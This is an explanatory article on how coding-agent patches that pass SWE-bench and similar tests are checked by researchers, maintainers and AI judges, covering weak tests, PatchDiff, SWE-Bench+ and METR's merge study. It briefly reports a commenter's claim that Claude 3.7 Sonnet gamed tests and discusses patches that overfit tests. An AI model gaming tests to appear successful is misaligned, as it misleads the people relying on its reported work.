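# Human Review of Coding-Agent Patches That Pass Tests, and Whether AI Judges Catch the Wrong Ones

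## How a coding agent's patch is graded, and how a wrong one can pass

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to search a project's files, edit them and run commands. It usually works in a loop that ends when it submits a patch, a set of code changes proposed to resolve a reported problem. To measure how often these patches are right, researchers and AI companies mostly run the project's own tests and count a patch as a success if the tests pass.

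Tests check only the behaviour people thought to test. When developers read patches that passed, they find some that leave the problem unfixed, some that break something else, and some that work but that no project would accept. Reading patches is slow, so researchers have also begun to use other language models to review them. Whether those models catch the wrong patches that tests miss depends a good deal on what counts as correct and who decides.

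### One issue, from report to score

Most of this work relies on a benchmark called SWE-bench. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. Users report bugs or request features there in *issues*, developers propose changes in *pull requests*, and the project's maintainers decide which pull requests to merge. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

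One of them, sphinx-8713, comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when the `napoleon_use_param` setting was on. The issue included code to reproduce the fault and a guess at where in the source it lay. A model attempting the task receives this text and the repository from just before the developers fixed it, but not the fix or the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a setup in which the agent has a command line and editing tools but no network access. Epoch AI, a research institute, also deletes all version history later than the issue, because that history contains the developers' fix.

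Once the model has submitted a patch, the grading program resets the repository to its earlier state, installs it, adds the test files from the developers' pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not apply cleanly, the program tries to repair its formatting, and if that also fails, the patch scores zero. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they serve as a proxy for whether the patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch has not broken behaviour that already worked. A patch gets credit only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks on which its patch meets this standard.

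On sphinx-8713, the tests caught a wrong patch. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the benchmark, edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The developers' patch (the *reference fix*, also called the gold patch) checks the setting first. One test checks the output when the setting is off, and SWE-Llama's patch failed it.

Most tasks have few tests aimed at the issue itself. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests, in a codebase of nearly 400,000 lines. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the grader runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. A patch can therefore break something that a different test file covers and still pass.

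### SWE-bench Verified

Companies releasing new models have mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published with the benchmark's creators. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers per task. They gave each task two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the issue text was and one for how far the FAIL_TO_PASS tests would reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 on either scale from any one developer was enough to remove a task. This rule, together with other major flaws that the developers flagged, removed 68.3% of the tasks.

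"Verified" in SWE-bench Verified means that developers checked the tasks, not the patches that agents later submitted. OpenAI was worried at the time that SWE-bench underestimated what models could do, so both rating scales covered ways a task could be unfair to the agent. Neither scale covered tests too weak to reject a bad patch, although developers could mention them in a free-text field. The screening therefore probably made correct patches less likely to fail, but there is much less reason to think that it made wrong patches less likely to pass.

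The tasks are also fairly small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the developers expected 39% of them to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django.

In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In the same post OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, because many of the remaining tasks had tests that fail correct patches and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed", but much of the research that re-examines passing patches has used it.

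### A wrong patch that passes and a right one that fails

An invented example shows both errors. A website splits a list of items into pages, and a function computes the number of pages. A user files an issue saying that 20 items at 10 per page produce three pages, the last one empty, and that no page should ever be empty.

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page + 1           # the code before any fix

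# The developers' tests
assert page_count(20, 10) == 2             # fails before the fix
assert page_count(27, 10) == 3             # passes before the fix

# Patch A replaces the return line with:
    return round(items / per_page)

# Patch B replaces it with:
    return math.ceil(items / per_page)
```

Patch A rounds to the nearest whole number. It gives 2 pages for 20 items and 3 for 27, so both tests pass and the benchmark records the issue as resolved. But it also gives 2 pages for 21 items, so the last item doesn't appear on any page. The old code handled 21 items correctly, so the patch fixes one bug and introduces a worse one. Neither test uses a number of items slightly above a full page, so the test suite has a *blind spot*, a kind of wrong behaviour that it does not check for.

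Patch B rounds up, as the issue requires, and also passes these two tests. But suppose the developers' pull request had also made a page size of zero raise an error with a particular message, and had added a test for that message. The user never mentioned page sizes of zero. Patch B would raise Python's ordinary division error, fail the extra test and receive no credit.

Both problems occur in real tasks. OpenAI describes scikit-learn-14520, a task in the original SWE-bench, where a user had noticed that a function ignores one of its arguments. To pass, a patch must issue a deprecation warning in the exact words the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see.

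Wang and colleagues give an example of the opposite error from SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating an ordinary two-dimensional point crashed with an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were 1 and 2. SymPy's check used a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number, and with evaluation off, the function's result always counted as true. The developers rewrote the check to test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. An agent called CodeStory instead made the program skip the check whenever evaluation is off. This stops the crash and passes the tests, but SymPy then accepts points with imaginary coordinates. Wang and colleagues exposed this with a new test that tries to create such a point, which the developers' version rejects and CodeStory's version allows.

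Program-repair researchers knew about this problem well before language models began writing patches. Their tools generated candidate edits and kept whichever passed the tests. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues argued that researchers who use the same tests to repair a program and to grade the repair cannot tell correct patches from patches that *overfit*, meaning they satisfy the tests without fixing the program. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) recounts that Qi and colleagues examined the output of three such tools, also in 2015, and found that most of the passing patches amounted to a single edit that deletes functionality. Since then, the field has called a patch that passes its tests merely "plausible".

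The parallel with coding agents is not exact, because the older tools searched against tests they could access, whereas an agent on SWE-bench does not see the tests that grade it. When its wrong patch passes, a gap in the tests is a more likely explanation than overfitting, unless the model saw the solution in training. Agents can still overfit tests that a model has written for them. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 of 229 patches that had passed model-written tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests.

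### Passing, correct, mergeable

Anyone with the grading program can check whether a patch passes the tests. To check whether it is *correct*, meaning that it does what the issue asks without breaking other behaviour, someone has to read the code, write further tests or compare the patch with the reference fix. Researchers define correctness differently. *ComPass* (2026), a paper on automated patch assessment, calls a passing patch correct only if it is semantically equivalent to the fix the developers intended. That can be too strict when the issue allows more than one reasonable behaviour. Wang and colleagues instead treat a difference from the reference fix as a reason to suspect the patch, and a person then has to decide whether it is correct.

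A *mergeable* patch is one that a maintainer would accept into the project, which requires adequate code quality as well as correctness. A third patch for the page counter might loop through the items one at a time and add a page whenever the current one fills up. It would always give the right answer, but a maintainer would probably still send it back and ask for the one-line version. For similar reasons, Jimenez and colleagues warned in the original SWE-bench paper that tests alone are not enough. They found that generated code was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human code.

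A patch can fall short of a maintainer's standard for merging and still be correct. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review passing patches and concluded that they would not merge roughly half. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Two of the reasons, failing at the patch's core function and breaking other code, are failures of correctness, but the third, low code quality, is not.

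### How to score a judge

An *AI judge* is a language model that decides whether a patch is correct or acceptable. Researchers measure its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with a *reference label*, the verdict they treat as true. The label may come from a human reviewer, a comparison with the reference fix, or the tests alone. A *false acceptance* occurs when the judge accepts a patch labeled wrong, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects a patch labeled right. Test suites make the same two errors. SymPy's tests falsely accepted CodeStory's patch, and the scikit-learn test falsely rejects any sound patch that lacks the unmentioned warning.

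Take 100 passing patches, of which human reviewers find 70 right and 30 wrong. A judge that accepts all 100 agrees with the reviewers 70% of the time, which sounds respectable for a judge that has caught nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them accepts:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

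The judge accepts 100% of the patches and the reviewers accept 70%, so chance agreement is 1.00 × 0.70 + 0 × 0.30 = 0.70. Observed agreement is also 0.70, so kappa is 0, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

A second judge accepts 63 of the 70 right patches and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. It agrees with the reviewers on 63 acceptances and 15 rejections, so raw agreement is 78%. It accepts 78 patches in all, so chance agreement is 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 0.612. Kappa is therefore 0.168 / 0.388, or about 0.43. The table adds a third judge with the same raw agreement as the second.

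| Judge | Right patches accepted (of 70) | Wrong patches accepted (of 30) | Agreement with reviewers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Second | 63 | 15 | 78% | 0.43 |
| Third | 51 | 3 | 78% | 0.55 |

The judge that catches none of the wrong patches has an agreement rate only eight percentage points below that of the second judge, which catches half of them. The third judge catches nine in ten but has the same agreement rate as the second, because it also rejects 19 correct patches, compared with the second's 7. Kappa is more informative than raw agreement here, but neither shows whether a judge's errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections. The false acceptance rate is the most relevant measure of whether a judge catches what the tests missed, but it depends on the denominator. The second judge's 15 false acceptances are 50% of the wrong patches but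 only 19% of the patches it accepted.

The choice of reference label can matter even more than the choice of statistic. All 100 patches passed the tests, so if test results are the reference label, all 100 count as right. The first judge then scores 100%, the second 78% and the third 54%. The ranking is reversed, and each wrong patch that a judge catches counts as a false rejection.

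## Researchers compare passing patches with the developers' fixes

Every SWE-bench task comes with a patch that the project's developers accepted, so researchers can check an agent's passing patch by comparing it with the developers' patch. They have done this for agents on SWE-bench, repairs to Google's internal code and model-written changes to open-source C projects. The share of passing patches they found to be wrong ranges from about a tenth to more than half. This range depends as much on the tests and on what the reviewers counted as wrong as on the models.

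### Reading 251 patches by eye

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined patches by SWE-agent running on GPT-4, then the best-scoring open-source agent on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of the 286 issues listed as resolved in the published results, they kept the 251 whose logs showed that every test had passed. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference fix, checking which files and lines were changed and what the code did. The whole group discussed any disagreements.

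The researchers attributed 78 of the 251 passes (31%) to weak tests. Of these patches, 32 were incorrect and 37 were incomplete, meaning they took the right approach but left out conditions or edge cases that the developers' fix handles. The other 9 changed different files or functions than the developers did. The researchers accepted 91 patches as correct, of which 76 solved the issue differently from the developers and 15 covered more cases than the developers' fix.

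They set aside the remaining 82 patches because the solution already appeared in the issue or in the comments below it. In sympy-16669, for example, the user had included the exact code needed. Leaked solutions matter when testing whether an agent can work out a fix for itself, but they don't show whether the patch is right, since a copied fix can be correct. Aleithan and colleagues nevertheless combined the leaks and the weak-test cases as "suspicious fixes" and excluded both to reach their headline result, a fall in the resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. They also excluded the 35 patches without confirming logs, which they did not inspect. (The paper elsewhere puts the corrected rate at 5.49%, which is the result of counting those 35 as successes.) Counting only the 251 inspected patches and removing only the 78 that they blamed on weak tests lowers the resolve rate from 10.9% to 7.5%.

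Aleithan later revised the classification of the same 251 patches in a 2025 master's thesis with the same title, so anyone quoting these figures should say which version they come from.

| Category | Paper, October 2024 | Thesis, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 19 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 33 |
| Different files or functions changed | 9 | 10 |
| All weak-test cases | 78 (31.1%) | 62 (24.7%) |
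| Solution or hint in the issue or comments | 82 (32.7%) | 84 (33.5%) |
| Correct | 91 (36.3%) | 105 (41.8%) |
| Resolve rate without suspicious fixes | 3.97% | 4.58% |

The thesis divides the leaks into 57 full solutions and 27 hints. One hint comes from a Django report about password-reset links that stay valid after a user changes their email address. The report names the function to edit and what to add to it.

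To test how much the leaks help, Aleithan took 64 issues that contained a solution or a hint and that another agent, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, had resolved. After Aleithan removed the solutions and hints from the issue text, the agent still resolved 39 of them. Agents don't always succeed twice on the same issue, so some of the 25 failures would probably have happened with the original text too. Even if a third of the passing patches come from issues with leaks, the share that depended on the leaks may be smaller.

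On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent with GPT-4 had 112 passing patches. The paper attributes 25 of those passes (22%) to weak tests, and the thesis attributes 19 (17%). Those shares are somewhat lower than on the full benchmark, but OpenAI's screening had not removed the problem.

### The tests that SWE-bench does not run

Reading code leaves a lot to the reader's judgement, and Wang and colleagues wanted firmer evidence. They studied CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, three stronger agents that had together produced 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. They chose these three because each agent's developers had released its code, a technical report or both.

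The SWE-bench grader runs only test files that the developers' pull request changed, so Wang and colleagues ran every test file in each repository, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference fix. They looked for tests that passed with the reference fix but failed with the agent's patch, then reran those tests 20 times on the reference version to exclude any that fail at random. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces, because a patch can fail one and still work.

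Running existing developer tests that the benchmark leaves out exposed 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) as wrong. In django-13279, for example, the task is to make Django write session data in an older format under a certain setting. CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests but failed an existing test in another file, because Django's function for reading the older format could not read what the patch wrote. Counting these patches as failures lowers the three agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. A benchmark could easily run the extra tests, since the developers had already written them.

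### How PatchDiff finds a difference

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find wrong patches that pass even the full set of developer tests. The tool tries to write a test on which the agent's patch and the reference fix give different results.

PatchDiff first discards any patch whose code is identical to the reference fix apart from comments. To find where each remaining patch might behave differently from the fix, it marks every function that either one changes, runs the project's tests on both versions and records the chain of calls from each test to a changed function. It then targets the first function in each chain that belongs to the project rather than its tests. Developers already test these functions directly, so they probably have definite expectations about how the functions should behave.

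The language model GPT-4o mini then receives both patches, the relevant code and an example of how the existing tests reach the target. It is told to reason about how each patch affects the target and to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It makes ten attempts per target, on up to ten targets, starting with those closest to the changed code. If a test fails with both patches, the model has up to two rounds to repair it so that it passes with the reference fix.

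PatchDiff discards tests that exercise anything other than the target functions. It then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

CodeStory's patch for sympy-22714, which stopped a crash by skipping a safety check, shows what such a test can reveal. SymPy rejects a point if a certain condition holds for any of its numerical coordinates. For a coordinate `c`, with `im` extracting the imaginary part, the condition in each version amounts to this:

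```python
im(c)                     # before any fix
im(c).is_zero is False    # reference fix: a stricter condition
evaluate and im(c)        # CodeStory: the old one, only with evaluation on
```

With evaluation off, `im(c)` counts as true for every number, so the original code rejects every point with numerical coordinates. The three versions behave as follows, with `I` standing for the imaginary unit:

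| Point | Evaluation | Before any fix | Reference fix | CodeStory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | off | Error | Accepted | Accepted |
| (I, 1) | on | Error | Error | Error |
| (I, 1) | off | Error | Error | Accepted |

Both patches fix the first row, which is the case the user complained about. They differ only in the third row, which the benchmark's tests do not cover. GPT-4o mini wrote a test for that case, creating the point `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`. The original code gave the right answer there, but only because it rejected everything, so CodeStory's patch broke a case that had worked.

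Without this test, someone reading the two patches would have to look up what `im` returns when evaluation is off to see the problem. The test shows the difference, but a person still has to decide whether SymPy should keep rejecting imaginary coordinates in that case.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%). Wang and colleagues tried two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose Python version those tools support. Neither found a difference for any of them, while PatchDiff found one for 56. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pynguin produced tests for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40. It mostly shows how hard it is to get automatic testing to run on large projects.

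| Agent | Passing patches | Fail other developer tests | Behave differently from the reference fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |
| Total | 877 | 68 | 260 |

The last two columns overlap, because 45 patches both fail a developer test and behave differently in a PatchDiff test.

### From different to wrong

Some of the 29.6% may be correct, since a patch can differ from the reference fix on a point that nobody specified. To find out how many of the 260 were wrong, Wang and colleagues judged a sample of 77 against the issue text, the developers' tests and the new tests. They counted a patch as correct if it did what the issue asked without introducing errors. They found 22 certainly incorrect and 4 certainly correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

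The 22 incorrect patches went wrong in these ways:

| Type of error | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks behaviour unrelated to the issue | 11 | sympy-22714: SymPy accepts imaginary coordinates when evaluation is off |
| Fixes the issue for only some valid inputs | 6 | scikit-learn-14496: a setting that should accept fractions between 0 and 1 still causes an error for some of them |
| Adds an unnecessary change that alters behaviour | 3 | django-15104: a repeated line puts duplicate entries in a list |
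| Contains a plain coding mistake | 2 | sympy-20801: the code refers to an exception type that it never defines |

Half of the 22 patches would also have failed if the benchmark had run all the developers' tests, but the other half pass them all.

One of the undecided cases, matplotlib-25311, concerns a crash when a user saves a figure. The figure holds a reference to its canvas, the object that draws it on screen, and Python can't save that object. CodeStory's patch removes the canvas before saving, so the figure has none when the user loads it again. The developers' patch keeps the canvas available after loading. Both patches stop the crash, and the issue doesn't specify whether a reloaded figure needs its canvas.

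The 4 correct patches were false alarms. In two, the difference came from a change in the reference fix that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, PatchDiff's test used invalid input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

Wang and colleagues also traced the cause of the difference in each of the 77 cases. In 36, both patches changed the same behaviour but implemented the change differently. In 21, the agent added something the developers hadn't, such as handling for an extra kind of input, and in 16 the two patches shared no changes. The other 4 differed because the agent left out something the developers included. Additions also caused 8 of the 22 definite errors, so a reviewer has good reason to look closely at anything in a patch that the issue didn't ask for.

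This result differs from that of SWE-Bench+, where incomplete fixes were the largest group of wrong patches. Both the agents and the method were different. A reader who goes through the reference fix line by line will notice anything missing from the agent's patch, but a missing line affects a test only if its absence changes the result.

To estimate the overall error rate, Wang and colleagues assumed that the sample was typical of all 260 patches that behaved differently, which implies that about 74 of them were wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff finding a difference, bringing the total to about 97 of 877, which they report as 11.0%. They estimate that wrong patches inflate the resolve rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the abstract). Roughly 4.5 of those points come from patches that fail the developers' existing tests, so PatchDiff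 and the manual inspection together account for about 2.

The 11% depends on how one treats the undecided patches. Wang and colleagues counted none of the 51 as wrong. If all were wrong, the same calculation would give an error rate of about 31% and an inflation of 18 points. Sampling error has a smaller effect. They report a margin of about nine percentage points on results from the sample, which would put the share of certainly wrong patches between 8% and 14%.

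The estimate also assumes that a patch is correct if it passed the developers' tests and PatchDiff found no difference. This may not hold, because PatchDiff found a difference for only 45 of the 68 patches that the developers' tests had shown to be wrong, missing about a third. It probably also missed errors that the developers' tests don't cover, so the true error rate is more likely to be above 11% than below it.

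### Tests that check less, or check the wrong thing

At Google, the gap between passing and correct patches depended heavily on the kind of bug. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) built an agent called Passerine on Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave it 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs from the company's internal tracker. Three of the researchers then checked the passing patches by hand and called a patch valid only if it was semantically equivalent to the developers' fix, ignoring any tests the developers had added.

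| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | At least one passing patch | At least one valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers, which detect memory and threading errors | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| An analyser that finds tests dependent on running order | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

The middle row has by far the largest gap. In these bugs, a test passes or fails depending on which other tests ran before it. Rondon and colleagues graded each patch by rerunning the tests only in the order given in the bug report. A patch could therefore pass by making that order work, even if the tests still depended on their order. The researchers suggest trying more orders, which might filter out many of these patches.

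Rondon and colleagues describe the gap between passing and valid patches as small for bugs reported by people, and the tests as strict. The gap is small in percentage points, but of the 20 bugs with a passing patch, 14 had a valid one. The agent never produced a valid fix for the other 6, or 30%, compared with 21% for the sanitizer bugs.

All of these figures count bugs, not patches. A bug counts as a success if one of the 20 attempts produced a valid patch, even if several others passed the tests but were wrong. A developer using the agent would still have to work out which of the passing patches to trust.

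The gap can be much wider in projects that weren't selected for having good tests. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and two smaller language models to rewrite 212 past changes to eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each change, the models received the source file, the name of the function and the developers' description of the change. They had one attempt and did not work as agents. The changes were small, with a median of 4 lines for bug fixes and 15 for new features. The researchers ran the project's tests on whatever compiled, and two PhD students inspected the results for all 212 changes.

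GPT-4o did best. The researchers could test 143 of its 212 patches, and 124 passed. But the inspectors judged only 69 of the 212 correct, and 9 of those were for a project that has no tests. So at most 60 of the 124 passing patches were correct, and at least 64, just over half, were wrong. In FFmpeg, all 56 of the GPT-4o patches that the researchers tested passed, although the inspectors judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct.

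This happens because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. Unlike SWE-bench tasks, many of the changes that Chong and colleagues studied had no test that the old code failed, so a patch could pass if it broke nothing the existing tests covered. Even a patch that did nothing could pass, and GPT-4o produced 15 such patches.

Most of GPT-4o's other errors, 76 in all, were attempted fixes that didn't work. Another 29 patches could not compile because they used names that don't exist in the project, and 9 deleted unrelated code. The remaining 14 were partial fixes. One was for a memory leak in libhl, a library of data structures. The function needed to release memory in two places, and GPT-4o's version did so in only one.

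The error rate is a poor guide to current agents, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and an agent that can search the project and run its tests would avoid many of these mistakes. But the weakness of the tests doesn't depend on the model. Passing an ordinary repository's tests may be much weaker evidence that an agent's patch is correct than passing SWE-bench's.

### Problems with using the reference fix as the standard

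All of these studies depend to some extent on the developers' patch, which is only one way to resolve the issue. Aleithan and colleagues accepted 76 patches that took a different approach, but they counted 9 others as failures for changing different files or functions than the developers had. In one Matplotlib case, the agent edited `cbook.py` and the developers edited `_axes.py`. If one function passes a bad value to another, a programmer can often fix the bug in either one, so a change in a different place is weak evidence that a patch is wrong.

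Their main example of an incorrect fix is also doubtful. Django's `OrderedSet` class stores its elements as the keys of a dictionary, and the issue was a request for a way to go through them in reverse. Aleithan and colleagues say that the developers' patch reverses the whole dictionary while the agent's patch reverses only its keys, so the two produce entirely different outputs. In Python, however, reversing a dictionary gives its keys in reverse order. If the patches work as described, both return the same elements and the agent's patch is probably correct. Aleithan's thesis repeats the example.

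Sometimes the developers' fix is the one with the bug. In sympy-23262, the developers and LearnByInteract both changed how SymPy prints a tuple (a fixed list of values in round brackets), adding a comma before the closing bracket. LearnByInteract's patch leaves the comma out when the tuple is empty, but the developers' patch always adds it, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is invalid Python. PatchDiff correctly reports a difference, but the difference counts against LearnByInteract's patch instead of the developers'.

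Developers can also depart from their own descriptions. Chong and colleagues found a function in jansson, a JSON library, that was supposed to return 0 when its input was not a JSON object, but the developers' version returned −1. A model that followed the description would therefore produce a patch that differed from the developers' fix. The standard used at Google requires equivalence to the developers' fix, so it is especially likely to reject correct patches in cases like these, and the shares of valid patches reported there may be too low.

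The reviewers were researchers and students, not the projects' maintainers. This is probably one reason Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided. A Matplotlib maintainer might know at once whether a reloaded figure needs its canvas. METR's study avoids this problem because maintainers reviewed the passing patches. Neither SWE-Bench+ nor the Google study had an undecided category, so their reviewers had to decide even when the issue was vague.

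The reviewers' consistency is also hard to judge. The number of patches judged correct rose from 91 in the SWE-Bench+ paper to 105 in the thesis, although the patches were the same. In the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Rondon and colleagues, one person judged each patch and consulted others only on difficult cases. The two students who worked with Chong and colleagues agreed on every patch, but most of the changes they reviewed were only a few lines long.

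The studies cover very few of the agents tested on SWE-bench. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries from 59 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard by September 2025. The inspections described here cover four systems: SWE-agent, CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The three that Wang and colleagues studied resolved between 53% and 62% of the issues, while the best entry on the leaderboard by then had reached 76.8%. A stronger agent may make fewer mistakes, but its patches also pass the tests on issues that the weaker agents failed, and nobody in these studies checked how good the tests are on those issues. Subtracting 6.4 points from its score would be a guess. Researchers would have to start again to inspect a new agent's patches by hand, but anyone can run PatchDiff's tests on them. Other researchers have since used added tests to rescore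 whole leaderboards.

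## Project maintainers review passing patches

In METR's March 2026 study, four active maintainers read agents' patches on GitHub and said whether they would merge them. METR had tried a smaller version seven months earlier, with its own staff as reviewers.

### Eighteen harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) followed a trial in which experienced open-source developers had unexpectedly worked more slowly when they used AI tools. METR suspected that agents' test scores overstate how useful the agents are, because tests measure only part of what a project needs. To check this, it used 18 issues from two projects in the trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Human developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue, and their changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

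Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic agent, passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR picked one attempt per task at random and had time to review 15 of them. Only 4 had passed the tests, and none of the 15 was fit to merge without changes.

| Problem | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests written | 10 | 4 |
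| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 (of 9 that needed any) | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 | 2 |

One task asked for a function that cuts a string into pieces without splitting an emoji or a combined character. Claude's version passed tests covering ten kinds of input, and METR judged it functionally identical to the developers' version. But it didn't use the library's existing counting function, and it checked the types of its arguments unnecessarily. It also checked whether a count was zero just after setting that count to at least one. Its tests and documentation were inadequate too. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the patch mergeable. The average for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, a rough guess based on comparing each patch with the developers' own.

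Another task was to write a function that runs a given operation on every element of an array. Claude's version returned the array afterwards, while the developers' version returned nothing. METR did not count the difference as a fault because the issue didn't specify what to return and the tests didn't check. Under the Google researchers' standard, which required equivalence to the reference fix, the patch would have been invalid.

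Four passing patches are far too few to estimate how often agents' work is mergeable. Both projects also require more documentation and testing than most software projects do, and METR had no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of the developers' own patches would have met all five criteria. A commenter on *METR Research Update*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, objected to the choice of Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it was notorious for ignoring what users wanted and gaming tests. The 2026 study used five models, real maintainers and a baseline of human patches.

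### Four maintainers and 95 issues

METR recruited the four maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the models passed the tests on those issues about as often as on the whole benchmark. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

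The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, but not all of these had passed the tests. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 passing patches. The other 31 appear to be failing patches that the maintainers reviewed during a pilot and a later check.

Those 31 patches matter because METR assumed in its main results that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. The true rate of false rejection may be higher, because METR did not choose the patches at random and OpenAI's later audit found many Verified tasks with tests that fail correct patches. Correcting for the observed rate made little difference to METR's results.

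For each review, METR removed any debugging files the agent had left behind, then uploaded the patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainer accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR did not tell maintainers who or what had written each patch. The blinding was imperfect, because maintainers knew that some patches came from humans and may have recognised the habits of AI-written code.

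The maintainers also saw the same issue several times, with a different patch each time, so they could have grown stricter or more lenient. METR spread these repeats over successive waves and checked for drift. After allowing for the model and the issue, the acceptance rate changed by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7, so there is no sign that the order mattered.

The reviews also differed from ordinary ones in lacking continuous integration, a service that most large projects use to run tests and style checks automatically on every proposed change. METR could not keep it running on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to do their best without it. Being told this probably made the maintainers more likely to trust that a patch worked, and so to miss some functional errors. The lack of style checks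 may have hurt the agents, because a contributor normally sees the results and fixes any problems before a maintainer looks at the code.

METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. The agents therefore faced a lower standard than a human contributor would. In the 2025 study, inadequate tests were the most common fault, affecting 14 of the 15 patches.

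### Maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes

A maintainer's decision is partly a matter of taste. To measure how much, METR randomly chose 47 of the reference fixes for the 95 issues and submitted them to the same maintainers. The projects had merged all 47 before the benchmark existed. The maintainers accepted 68% of them.

Most of the rejected human fixes were close to acceptable. The maintainers rated the 47 fixes 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at 80% or more. METR concludes that subjective judgement partly determines whether a nearly mergeable patch gets merged. A single rejection is therefore fairly weak evidence that a project would never have accepted the patch.

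To allow for this, METR divides each model's merge rate by the human one. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human fixes. The reference fixes all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

The division gives the true share of mergeable patches if maintainers reject good patches a third of the time, whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the adjusted score is too high. Suppose half of a model's patches are mergeable, and maintainers accept 68% of those and 10% of the rest. They would accept 34% + 5% = 39% overall, and the adjusted score would be 57% instead of 50%.

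The baseline could also make the agents look worse than they are. The human fixes are part of each project's history, so a maintainer might recognise one and approve it without close review, which would raise the 68% baseline and lower every adjusted score. The age of the issues is a smaller concern, because maintainers whose standards have risen since then would apply the new standards to the old human fixes too. The same is true of the missing automatic checks, which affect human and agent patches alike.

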